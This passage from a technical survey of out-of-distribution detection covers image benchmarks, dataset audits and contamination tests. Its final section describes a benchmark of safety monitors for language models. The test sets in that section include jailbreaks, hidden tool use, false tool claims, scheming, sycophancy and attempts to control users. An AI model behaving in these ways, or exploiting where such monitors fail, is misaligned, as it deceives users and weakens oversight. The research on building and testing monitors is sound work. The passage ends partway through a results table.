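| Energy | None | 0.9947 | 1.85% |
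| EOE | Text prompts | 0.9951 | 1.65% |
| MM-OOD | Text prompts and generated images | 0.9956 | 1.43% |

Dropping the softmax from MCM, which leaves the largest similarity as the score, accounts for nearly all the improvement. It cuts FPR@95 by 4.25 points, and MM-OOD cuts it by only another 0.16 points. The outlier names did help with food, where FPR@95 was 1.12% for MM-OOD and 1.93% for the largest similarity, but the largest similarity did slightly better with birds and pets. Differences this small are weak evidence about the methods, because the largest similarity takes one line of code and already solves the test almost completely.

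### OpenOOD v1.5 and its full-spectrum test

OpenOOD v1.5 was an attempt to make such comparisons harder and more consistent. Zhang and colleagues ran about 40 methods on four ID sets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1k and a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k called ImageNet-200. They also set aside separate images for tuning, because some earlier researchers had tuned their detectors on the same OOD images they used for testing. The ImageNet-1k benchmark has these parts:

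| Role | Images |
|---|---|
| ID | 45,000 ordinary ImageNet-1k photographs |
| Near OOD | SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet-21k classes) and NINCO (5,879 hand-picked images) |
| Far OOD | iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a selection from a large general photo collection |
| Additional ID images in the full-spectrum test | ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other corruptions), ImageNet-R (other styles, such as cartoons) and ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) |

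The results date from 2023 and 2024 and are now mainly a baseline. No method was best in every test. Nearest-neighbour distance, for instance, did better than MSP on near OOD images when CIFAR-10 was the ID set (0.906 against 0.880) but worse when ImageNet-1k was (0.711 against 0.760). ASH and ReAct, which alter the network's activations before computing a score, were the two best methods for a ResNet-50 but did much worse on vision transformers.

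Scores fell sharply in the full-spectrum test. The AUROC of MSP on a ResNet-50 dropped from 0.760 to 0.608 for near OOD images and from 0.852 to 0.723 for far ones. MOS, a method that sorts classes into groups before choosing among them, had the smallest drop for near OOD images, from 0.729 to 0.662.

These averages understate the problem, because nearly half the ID images in the full-spectrum test are still ordinary photographs. The AUROC for a mixed ID group is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by size. With 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 altered or newly collected ones, the AUROC for the second group, A, satisfies

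0.608 = 0.474 × 0.760 + 0.526 × A,

which gives A ≈ 0.47. MSP therefore ranked a picture from this group as more novel than a picture of an unknown class slightly more than half the time.

MSP may still be useful, depending on what the flag is for. The network's accuracy fell from 76.2% on ordinary images to 54.4% on the mixture, which by the same arithmetic means about 35% on the added images. A flag on a cartoon dog counts as a false alarm in this benchmark, but a system meant to avoid errors should have withheld many of the network's answers on the added images, since about two thirds of them were wrong.

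Zhang and colleagues also made an early comparison of pretrained models of the same size. Without any training on ImageNet, CLIP detected far OOD images much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier in both the standard and full-spectrum tests, but its results on near OOD images were mixed. DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images, did better than the ordinary classifier in every case after the researchers trained a linear classifier on its features.

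### Splitting ImageNet itself into known and unknown classes

In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection...*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) found that common tests no longer distinguished between the performance of CLIP-based methods. With ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution (ID) set and the usual far-OOD sets, all nine methods they tried had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.95. They attributed this to the large difference between the ID and OOD images.

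Harder OOD sets have another flaw if they come from a different source than the ID images. Photographs from two collections can differ in framing, resolution or style, and detectors often react more strongly to these differences than to a new class. A detector may then achieve a good AUROC partly by recognising which collection an image came from.

*ImageNet-X* avoids this by taking both its ID and OOD classes from ImageNet-1k. Noda and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to sort the 1,000 classes into 558 families. They then split each family between ID and OOD, giving each side 500 classes and 25,000 images. For example, Dalmatians are ID and Great Pyrenees are OOD. CLIP may well have learned both breeds in pretraining, so the test measures whether a detector can recognise that an image lies outside the listed ID classes.

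*ImageNet-FS-X* applies the same split to ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. OpenOOD's full-spectrum test adds cartoons and corrupted images only to the ID side, so an unusual style is a sign that an image is ID. In ImageNet-FS-X, such images appear on both sides, which makes style a weak clue to whether an image is ID.

The table shows the AUROC of six of the nine methods. NegLabel, EOE and CLIPN-A use extra labels or prompts to represent OOD images. NegPrompt and IDPrompt learn such prompts from a few ID images.

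| Method | Older far sets | Older near sets | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.905 | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.688 |
| NegLabel | 0.948 | 0.704 | 0.722 | 0.685 |
| EOE | 0.931 | 0.679 | 0.771 | 0.718 |
| CLIPN-A | 0.938 | 0.825 | 0.771 | 0.698 |
| NegPrompt | 0.927 | 0.769 | 0.810 | 0.751 |
| IDPrompt | 0.904 | 0.604 | 0.674 | 0.623 |

NegLabel ranked first of the nine methods on the older far-OOD test sets but eighth on ImageNet-X, so a developer who chose the method with the best far-OOD score would have picked one of the worst at separating closely related classes.

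Eight of the nine methods scored higher on ImageNet-X than on the older near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, perhaps because CLIP had to consider only 500 known classes instead of 1,000. The advantage of ImageNet-X is that its known and unknown images come from the same source, which makes the cause of an error easier to identify.

Every method did worse on ImageNet-FS-X than on ImageNet-X, by 3.7 to 7.3 points, but their ranking changed little (rank correlation 0.90). Methods that learn from a few ID images lost 5.9 points on average, and the others lost 5.3. Noda and colleagues suggest that the first group lost more because learning from those images ties a method to their style. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference is small and CLIPN-A, which does not learn from ID images, lost the most.

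A third benchmark, *Wilds-FS-X*, uses wildlife camera photographs and satellite images. CLIP named the right animal in only 8% of the ID wildlife photographs from familiar camera locations. Learning from a few labelled images raised this to as much as 45%, but NegLabel, which uses no such images, was still the best OOD detector on the wildlife data, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.714 for the best method that learned from examples. Better classification therefore did not lead to better detection. On the satellite images, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.565. CLIP's success on everyday photographs did not carry over to these specialised images.

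### Larger models

Larger models, or those with broader pretraining, might learn features that separate more kinds of images. Li and colleagues tested this with twelve networks, from a small ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1k to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, the largest DINOv2 model. For each network, they compared the best of six detectors with their oracle, which is trained on both ID and OOD examples.

The larger networks detected OOD images better. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the largest logit missed 80% of ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-50 and 45% with the largest DINOv2. But the features became more informative only slowly as the networks grew. Even for the largest model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below a perfect score, a gap that Li and colleagues count as over 5% irreducible error.

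The best ordinary detector remained below the oracle as the networks grew. As with the smaller networks, much of the difference disappeared when Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose the directions for the Mahalanobis distance.

Detectors also confused ambiguous images with novel ones, even on large models. Li and colleagues tested several uncertainty scores on networks that included the largest DINOv2. The scores separated ImageNet photographs that have several valid labels from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only around 0.6.

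They also plotted the AUROC of MSP against ImageNet accuracy for 54 networks, covering nine architectures and six ways of pretraining. Among the weaker networks, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy. On ImageNet-OOD, the relationship weakened above about 75% accuracy, where networks with similar accuracy could have quite different AUROCs. The pretraining data explained part of this variation, and AUROC rose most sharply for networks trained on ImageNet-21k, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images. Because the comparison used only MSP, it cannot show whether the best choice of score also changes with the network.

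### Two detectors on frozen features

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) asked whether the choice of detector matters less as the pretrained network, or *backbone*, improves. They froze the backbones, meaning they did not train them further, and gave the detectors in-distribution (ID) images without class labels.

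One detector was a Mahalanobis distance to the average of all ID features, with a single Gaussian in place of one per class. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features to estimate how their density changes around each point. It computes

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z),

where s(z) is the gradient of the log density at the feature vector z and κ(z) measures how sharply the density curves there. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, ‖s(z)‖² is the squared distance from the centre and κ(z) is d. Most samples lie at a squared distance close to d, so T is near 1. ReSCOPED flags an image whose T is unusual among the ID images.

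Both detectors ran on three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. ImageNet-200 was the in-distribution set, and the table gives the average AUROC against SSB-hard and NINCO.

| DINOv3 size | Mahalanobis distance | ReSCOPED | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.707 | 0.614 | 0.093 |
| Base | 0.797 | 0.834 | 0.037 |
| Large | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.005 |

The detectors improved and their results became more similar. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.833 on the same OOD sets for MSP with a ResNet-18 trained on the ImageNet-200 labels. Without labels, the small DINOv3 scored well below that and the large one scored above it.

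Increasing model size did not help on every test. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and house numbers as OOD, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell slightly as the model grew, from 0.997 to 0.983. With CIFAR-100 as OOD, the two detectors already had the same AUROC on the small model (0.864), so there was no gap for a larger model to narrow. The ImageNet-200 test is the most informative because neither detector is close to a perfect score, but it compares only two detectors on three models from one family.

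### How training changes the best choice

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that the ranking of detectors depends strongly on the network. It compares 22 scores on two main architectures, VGG-13 (an older convolutional network trained from scratch) and a vision transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The ID sets were CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used CLIP features to sort the OOD sets into near, middle and far groups, then identified the scores that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best one.

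For VGG-13, the largest logit and the energy score were most often among the best scores on near OOD images. As the OOD images became more distant, the best scores were more often those based on the geometry of the features. The fine-tuned transformer did not show this shift. Its best scores often measured how badly an image's features could be reconstructed from the main directions of variation in the ID features.

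Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate this difference to *neural collapse*, a pattern that can develop late in training. The features of each class cluster around their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and the final layer's weights align with those averages. VGG-13 showed this pattern strongly and the transformer only weakly. Networks with similar degrees of collapse tended to have similar rankings of the scores, but this correlation does not show that collapse causes the rankings.

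They then tried to use the pattern to choose detectors without any OOD data. They trained a simple model on the VGG-13 networks to recommend scores based on eight measurements of collapse. For ResNet-18 networks not used in training, it recommended about eight of the 22 scores. Compared with always using the strongest single score, using the best score on each shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best of all 22 by 55% to 80%. The method did not carry over to large or pretrained models. On 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

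The analysis also shows more mixed results for two remedies for the Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein's feature normalisation improved it in 93% of cases for VGG-13 and 61% for the transformer, but the normalised distance rarely ranked among the best scores on these small datasets. On ImageNet, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other. Keeping only the main directions of variation in the ID features improved the distance in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks. This filter needs no OOD images, so it partly addresses Li and colleagues' objection about irrelevant directions, but the filtered distance never ranked among the best scores.

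### Whether these results conflict

The studies of scale and training mostly measure different things:

| Study | Networks | Quantity compared |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Twelve, up to the largest DINOv2 | The best of six detectors against an oracle that has seen OOD examples |
| Barkley and colleagues | Frozen pretrained models, including three sizes of DINOv3 | Two label-free detectors against each other |
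| Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier | Mainly small convolutional networks and a fine-tuned transformer | The ranking of 22 detectors |

Two detectors can perform similarly while both remain well below an oracle. On the large DINOv3, the Mahalanobis distance and ReSCOPED differed by only 0.005, but each still misranked about 11% or 12% of ID and OOD pairs. Their similar performance does not show how much of that error a better detector could remove. It is consistent with the changing rankings on VGG-13 and the fine-tuned transformer, since Barkley and colleagues also found that the better detector varied among weaker backbones.

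The studies would conflict only if the convergence applied to detectors in general, and the CLIP results count against that. On ImageNet-X, nine methods built on CLIP ranged from 0.674 to 0.810, so the choice of method mattered greatly even with a large pretrained model. The comparison with DINOv3 is indirect, because many of those methods change the text prompts as well as the score, and they were not tested on a series of increasingly large CLIP models. For now, the evidence supports the narrower conclusion that two label-free detectors perform about equally well on the features of the largest DINOv3 model tested. An oracle trained on the same features would show whether the two detectors are close to the limit or are both missing information that the model contains.

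## Audits of whether test data are new to web-scale models

An OOD image can be a bad test if it contains an object from one of the known classes, because the benchmark then counts an error when a detector correctly accepts it. It can also be a bad test if the model was pretrained on many similar images, because a good score then does not show how the model handles unfamiliar data. Anyone can inspect the images for known objects, but checking for similar pretraining data requires knowledge of the model's training set.

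### Known objects in supposedly unfamiliar images

In *In or Out?*, Julian Bitterwolf, Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein audited the OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet-1k in 2023. They drew 400 random images from each set and looked for objects from the 1,000 known classes, leaving out unclear cases.

| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places (scenery) | 59.5% |
| Species (plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% |
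| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some classes overlap by definition, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1k. Other images happen to show a known object, such as a plane in a picture of the sky. The "striped" class in Textures often shows zebras, which are a known class. This overlap may partly explain why logit scores did no better than chance on striped surfaces in the experiments by Li, Lu and colleagues.

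These errors put a ceiling on the measured performance of even a perfect detector. Suppose a detector ranks every truly unfamiliar image above every ID image, and scores images of known objects like any other ID image. On SSB-hard its AUROC would be

0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5 = 0.79.

The true ceiling may be somewhat higher, because a small known object in the background may not make an image look like an ordinary ID photograph. But SSB-hard is one of the two near-OOD sets in OpenOOD v1.5, so the test images probably cause some of the errors on that benchmark.

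Contaminated test images penalise stronger models more. One image in the audit showed an empty desert road beside a pole, which is an ImageNet-1k class. A vision transformer recognised the pole, and the benchmark counted its confidence as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 recognised nothing, and the benchmark counted its rejection of the image as correct. When the auditors removed such images from their Species sample, the transformer's miss rate fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. The contaminated images had therefore hidden part of the Mahalanobis distance's advantage over MSP.

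### NINCO and later test sets

The same auditors built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a cleaner test set with 64 classes. They checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions and biological classifications, and rejected it if it fit any synonym in an ImageNet label. For example, they rejected the Sumatran orangutan because one label includes the word "orangutan", although the label's Latin name covers only the Bornean species. They then inspected every image themselves, with a classifier's top five predictions on screen to remind them of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They removed any image with a partly visible object from an ImageNet class, any doubtful case, and any image that did not show the OOD object itself, such as a photograph of animal tracks.

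Rankings on NINCO differed from those on the older sets. For one transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the best method changed from ViM to the Mahalanobis distance, and relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place to second. With MSP as the score, networks pretrained with CLIP were the best detectors on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, did better on NINCO. NINCO also contains different classes, so cleaning may not account for all of these changes. The comparison on Species before and after cleaning is better evidence that contamination distorts results.

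Evaluating each NINCO class separately also reveals failures that the average hides. The best combination of network and score missed 27.5% of images on average across the classes, but 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the network often mistook for sea lions. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21k labelled 92% of the fur seal images "fur seal", so the images contained enough information to tell the two animals apart.

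Without pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the same type of transformer missed 60.0% with the same score. The pretrained network might have had an unfair advantage, because ImageNet-21k includes some of the NINCO classes. The auditors compared the NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k to those that do not, and found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped. Training on the overlapping classes as labels does not seem to explain the improvement, though the network may have learned from similar images with other labels.

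NINCO became a common test. OpenOOD v1.5 includes it, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a reliable benchmark for ImageNet-1k. But Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, warned that NINCO's images come from different sources than ImageNet's, a problem ImageNet-X was later designed to avoid. They showed how detectors react to framing by zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's prediction stayed the same, but the image moved almost 40% down the rankings of two detectors, towards OOD.

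Yang and colleagues chose 637 classes from ImageNet-21k, whose images were collected in the same way as those of ImageNet-1k. They excluded broader and narrower terms for known classes, and all living things, because biological categories overlap (the class "herbivore" contains cattle). They spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye and six hours on a final review of the 31,807 images. One reviewer would have had about 0.7 seconds per image, so this check was probably less thorough than NINCO's.

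### Corruptions that web-scale models have already seen

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that older tests with corrupted images are no longer OOD for models trained on web data. The corruptions in ImageNet-C are rare in ImageNet's clean training photographs but common on the web. The researchers easily found similar images in LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images, by searching for the names of the corruptions. A model trained on such data may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included blurred and noisy images, rather than because it handles unfamiliar images well.

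The researchers designed six new distortions that should be rare even on the web. They made more than 130,000 images by applying each distortion at five intensities to photographs from 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and bottle. The benchmark measures classification accuracy, not OOD detection.

To check that the distorted images were still recognisable, they took a large vision transformer pretrained on two billion captioned web images and fine-tuned it on other photographs with the same distortions. The table gives its accuracy before and after fine-tuning, and compares the best person with the best model.

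| Distortion | Before | After | Best person and best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures with matching colours | 45.2% | 80.6% | Similar |
| Bent vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | Similar |
| Shifted strips and colour channels ("glitched") | 69.8% | 96.8% | Similar |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% | Model much better |
| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | Model much better |
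| Stickers cut from other images | 24.6% | 67.4% | Model much better |

The human results come from 19 students who completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. They saw each image for up to 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The best models matched or beat the best human observers overall, although people still did better than every model on the strongest vertical lines. In earlier studies of this kind, people had done far better than models. The models also made different mistakes from people. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement in errors than chance and 1 means identical errors, their agreement with people ranged from 0 to 0.4.

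The comparison slightly favours the models, since it takes the best of a large group and gives people little time. The group included 58 vision models, and the researchers also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of the images. Newer versions of both exist.

Li, Klein and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that their LAION-C images are further from LAION's than ImageNet-C's are. They could easily find ImageNet-C's corruptions by searching. Models were less accurate on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. The third kind of evidence is the *Fréchet inception distance*, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets of image features. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The low accuracy is weak evidence of novelty, because an image can be difficult without being new. The distance compares whole collections, so it cannot show that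 a particular distortion never occurs in LAION.

The extra training raised accuracy on vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%, so the distortion had not destroyed the information needed to recognise the object. The model had lacked practice, as one would expect if the distortion were new to it, but a distortion that was rare in pretraining could produce the same improvement.

### When "OOD" means "difficult"

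Vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, have no fixed list of known classes. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes another definition of OOD, under which an object is OOD if it is incidental to the scene, like a book in a picture of a living room, or has an unusual form, like a skateboard shaped like a cake.

Their images come from four existing collections of everyday and street scenes, with labels for the objects in them. Two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each label matched its image. Each model flagged an object if its label scored below 0.05 or lower than another label. Objects flagged by only one model form the simpler OOD group (about 22,000 items), and objects flagged by both form the harder group (about 18,000). The researchers then checked samples by hand.

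The tested models had to say whether an image contained a given object and also answer a reversed version of the question, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | ID | Simpler OOD | Harder OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
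| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

The technical report cited for Gemini describes version 1.5. Newer models now exist, so these figures do not describe the current state of the art. In Lin and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better on the harder group than on the simpler one, although they write that every model did worse on the harder group.

The large drop from ID to OOD could occur without a distribution shift, because selecting items that other models get wrong can produce the same pattern. For example, suppose 1,000 pictures come from a single distribution, and the object is hard to see in 100 of them. Two scoring models each flag 80% of the hard pictures and 10% of the clear ones, independently of each other within each kind of picture. A third model is right on 60% of the hard pictures and 95% of the clear ones.

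| Flagged by | Hard pictures | Clear pictures | Third model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither scoring model | 4 | 729 | 95% |
| One scoring model | 32 | 162 | 89% |
| Both scoring models | 64 | 9 | 64% |

The third model's accuracy falls by 31 points from the first row to the last, although the distribution is the same and only the share of hard pictures has changed.

Several features of OODBench make this a serious concern. Only one label can score highest in an image, so the rule as written flags at least two objects in any photograph with three kinds of labelled object. LLaVA-NeXT-8B uses a CLIP network to process images, so it may share the weaknesses that led CLIP to flag an item. The researchers also used difficulty to choose the number of scoring models. They tried one to four, found that accuracy was generally lowest with two, and took this as a sign that two came closest to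 real OOD data.

Lin and colleagues argue that their items are not merely difficult. They used the object detector YOLOv8 to collect a separate set of hard images, and found that only 206 of 5,079 harder OOD items (about 4%) were also in that set. Models also performed differently on the two sets. Gemini's accuracy fell from 91.9% on ID items to 85.9% on the hard images and 66.8% on the OOD items, while LLaVA-NeXT-8B did worse on the hard images (56.7%) than on the OOD items (74.5%). This shows that the OOD items are difficult for different reasons from the images that confuse YOLOv8, but not that they are new to the models.

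The researchers also checked training data directly by applying their selection rule to the training images of COCO, one of the four collections, and examining 50 open models trained on those images. For each selected object, they checked whether any of the text paired with that image in training mentioned it. For 49 of the 50 models, the estimated share of objects mentioned was at most 5%, even at the upper end of the margin of error. However, captions often leave out incidental objects, so the selection rule would be expected to produce low overlap. A model whose training text never mentioned the book in one living-room image may still have learned about books from thousands of other images.

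Lin and colleagues cannot inspect the training data of GPT-4o and Gemini, which is private. They infer that the items are OOD for these models too because their accuracy fell by roughly as much as that of two open models. This inference again treats difficulty as evidence of novelty. OODBench is good evidence that these models overlook incidental and unusual objects, but not that the objects lie outside their training distribution.

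### Inferring training data from a model's behaviour

If a developer does not disclose the training data, outsiders can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given dataset. Researchers have developed such methods mainly for language models, to find out whether a model has trained on the questions used to test it, a problem known as *contamination*. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, evaluated three of them:

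- *LLM Dataset Inference* compares the suspect texts with similar texts that the model has definitely not seen. It combines many weak signs of familiarity, such as how well the model predicts each text, and tests whether the suspect texts look more familiar overall.
- *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* works in a similar way but uses a second language model to write the comparison texts.
- *CoDeC* measures how often the model becomes less confident about a text when another example from the same dataset comes before it. Examples usually help with unfamiliar data, so a frequent loss of confidence suggests that the model has already learned the dataset.

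Across 25 models and several kinds of data, only 201 of 335 outcomes (60%) were correct. Two model families with public training data show why. Pythia trained on the Pile, a large text collection with a held-out part drawn from the same sources. OLMo 2 trained on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on those of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP.

| Method | Correct on Pythia, of 32 | Correct on OLMo 2, of 18 |
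|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 | 12 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 | 13 (3 not run) |
| CoDeC | 16 | 9 |

LLM Dataset Inference worked well on Pythia, where the suspect and comparison texts came from the same distribution. On OLMo 2, it indicated that all three model sizes had trained on the training questions of all three benchmarks, which was right for GSM8K but wrong for MMLU and DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's training and test questions may differ in difficulty or style. A model can then predict one group more accurately without having trained on either, and the method counts this difference as evidence of training.

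Post-Hoc Dataset Inference had a related problem because its second model, trained on only 2,000 documents, generated unconvincing text. For one part of the Pile, a classifier could distinguish real from generated passages with an AUROC of 0.88 from the text alone. With a generator trained on far more data, the AUROC fell to 0.55, and the number of correct outcomes on Pythia rose from 12 to 23. CoDeC labelled every part of the Pile as contaminated, whether or not Pythia had been trained on it.

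The study covers text, and the error rates may differ for images. But a similar test for images would also need comparison data that is both unseen and from the same distribution. Outsiders who do not know what the model trained on have no sure way to obtain such data, so they often cannot establish that an input is new to the model.

### Four ways to obtain new inputs

Researchers can instead try to make sure in advance that test data is new.

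| Approach | What it can establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic novelty | The pattern is unlikely to occur in the training data | It may not resemble the shifts that occur in use |
| Data created after training | The model did not train on that exact item | The item may still come from the training distribution |
| Open training corpora | Whether the item, or something like it, occurs in the data | Researchers must decide what counts as similar |
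| Retraining on restricted data | The model learned without a chosen kind of input | The result applies to the retrained model |

Synthetic images are easy to make and can be used to test closed models, but they may not stay new. The LAION-C paper asks developers not to train on the dataset, but anyone can download it, and future models may be trained on copies from the web. Simple synthetic images can expose faults even if they are not new. In the NINCO study, a ConvNeXt using the Mahalanobis distance as its score classified every plain black, white and grey image as ID.

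Testing a model on data created after its training requires a reliable date for the end of training, including any later fine-tuning. This approach is better at ruling out memorised answers than at producing OOD inputs, because a new photograph of an ordinary cat is still a familiar kind of image. The exception is data showing something that did not exist before training ended.

Searching an open training corpus is the most direct way to check whether an existing model has trained on a test image. A search can prove that it has, but finding nothing is weaker evidence because the search may miss a close match. Li, Klein and colleagues note that measuring how far a test set is from the training data requires a precise definition of both domains. The result can depend on whether the search is for an exact copy, another blurred photograph or another picture of the same animal.

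Retraining a model without a concept is the surest way to make that concept new to it, as in the small experiment that left dogs out of CIFAR-10. Researchers have also used restricted training to test monitors for language models. But repeating the pretraining of a large model is expensive, and removing every example of a concept from web data is difficult. It is cheaper to compare existing models with different training data, as the NINCO audit did to study the effect of ImageNet-21k pretraining, but those models can differ in other ways. The pretrained transformer was also the better classifier, with 86.0% accuracy on ImageNet-1k against 81.1% for the model it was compared with, so its better detection may not come from having seen a particular kind of image.

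## Experiments with language models

Unlike an image classifier, a language model that writes open text has no fixed list of classes. It produces a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. Because tokens can spell out any written answer, OOD can't mean that an input's class is missing, so researchers have to define it by comparison with a reference set of texts. The pretraining data is a poor reference because it is so broad. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that the boundary between ID and OOD is blurred for models trained on web-scale text. Most experiments therefore use a narrower reference, such as the fine-tuning data or a collection of acceptable prompts.

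In open text, either the prompt or the response can also be unusual. A user may send a request written in code, or ask an everyday question and receive a response unlike anything in the reference set. A detector that checks only prompts cannot catch the second case.

### Four signals

*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the text has T tokens and the model gives token t the probability p_t, given everything before it, then

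perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)/T).

A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as unsure as someone guessing a coin flip. Averaging over tokens can hide a short anomaly. Suppose 99 tokens of a conversation each have a probability of 0.5 and one crucial token has a probability of 0.001. The conversation's perplexity is 2.13. A harmless conversation whose tokens all have a probability of 0.45 has a perplexity of 2.22, so it looks more unusual than the one with the anomaly.

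Perplexity can also be low because a model has failed. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested a model that summarises BBC news articles. Using the perplexity of its summaries to detect articles from CNN and the Daily Mail gave an AUROC of 0.417, worse than chance. They mention a known failure in which such a model responds to a CNN article with "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase like this is easy to predict, which may explain part of the result.

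The *base-to-fine-tuned ratio* corrects for texts that are hard to predict in general. It compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

score = log p_base(x) − log p_tuned(x).

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on ophthalmology. A text about a rare eye disease has a log probability of −120 under the base model and −100 under the fine-tuned one, so it scores −20. A poem of the same length has log probabilities of −80 and −90, so it scores +10. The medical text has the higher perplexity under the fine-tuned model, but the ratio correctly flags the poem. The base model serves as a substitute for the unknown OOD density in the ideal likelihood ratio. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object that this method requires running two large models and assumes that the base model covers every anomaly. A new attack to which both models assign the same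 low probability would not stand out.

The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from an average relative to their normal variation, needs a single vector for each text. A language model produces one vector per token, so the developer must combine them. Hofmann and colleagues give a small example in which averaging fails. Each ID text has one token near the point (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can separate them.

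Early work raised doubts about using a fine-tuned model's features at all. Ganguly and colleagues recount a 2023 finding by Uppaal, Hu and Li that pretrained language models represent texts from different domains as distinct clusters. Fine-tuning for a task breaks up these clusters, and OOD texts can end up in the gaps between the fragments.

The last signal is disagreement within an ensemble. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a simple version with five *guard models*, classifiers that read a conversation and estimate whether it is unsafe. The ensemble's score is the highest of the five, so one model can flag a conversation even if the other four do not.

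### A benchmark of unforeseen failures

Feng and colleagues studied whether guard models recognise kinds of misbehaviour that their developers had not foreseen. Existing guard models are hard to test for this because developers train them on vast safety datasets. Researchers would have to invent several new kinds of failure, and developers would probably train the next generation of models on those too. Feng and colleagues instead trained their own monitors on data that left out certain known failures. They call the resulting benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

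The restricted data consists of about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and about 534,000 general instruction-following examples. The monitors start from pretrained models whose web training data probably described many of the omitted failures. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn what counts as safe mainly in post-training, and that the failures are therefore OOD relative to the post-training data.

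Seven test sets contain the omitted failures. In four of them the prompts themselves differ from the training data:

- *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training
- false claims about the use of software tools
- tool use that the assistant hides from the user
- computer code with security flaws

The other three combine ordinary prompts with unusual responses, in which the assistant schemes, flatters the user excessively or tries to control the user. As a check, another language model looked for each set's defining property in samples of the data. It found the property in at least 92.8% of test conversations and under 4% of training conversations, except for controlling behaviour, which it found in 7.8% of the guard model's training data. Feng and colleagues believe most of the training matches are false positives.

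They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of safe ID conversations, then measured *recall*, the share of unsafe conversations flagged. To combine a guard model with an OOD detector, they added the two scores, weighting the detector as heavily as they could without lowering recall on familiar unsafe conversations. The table shows recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters.

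| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
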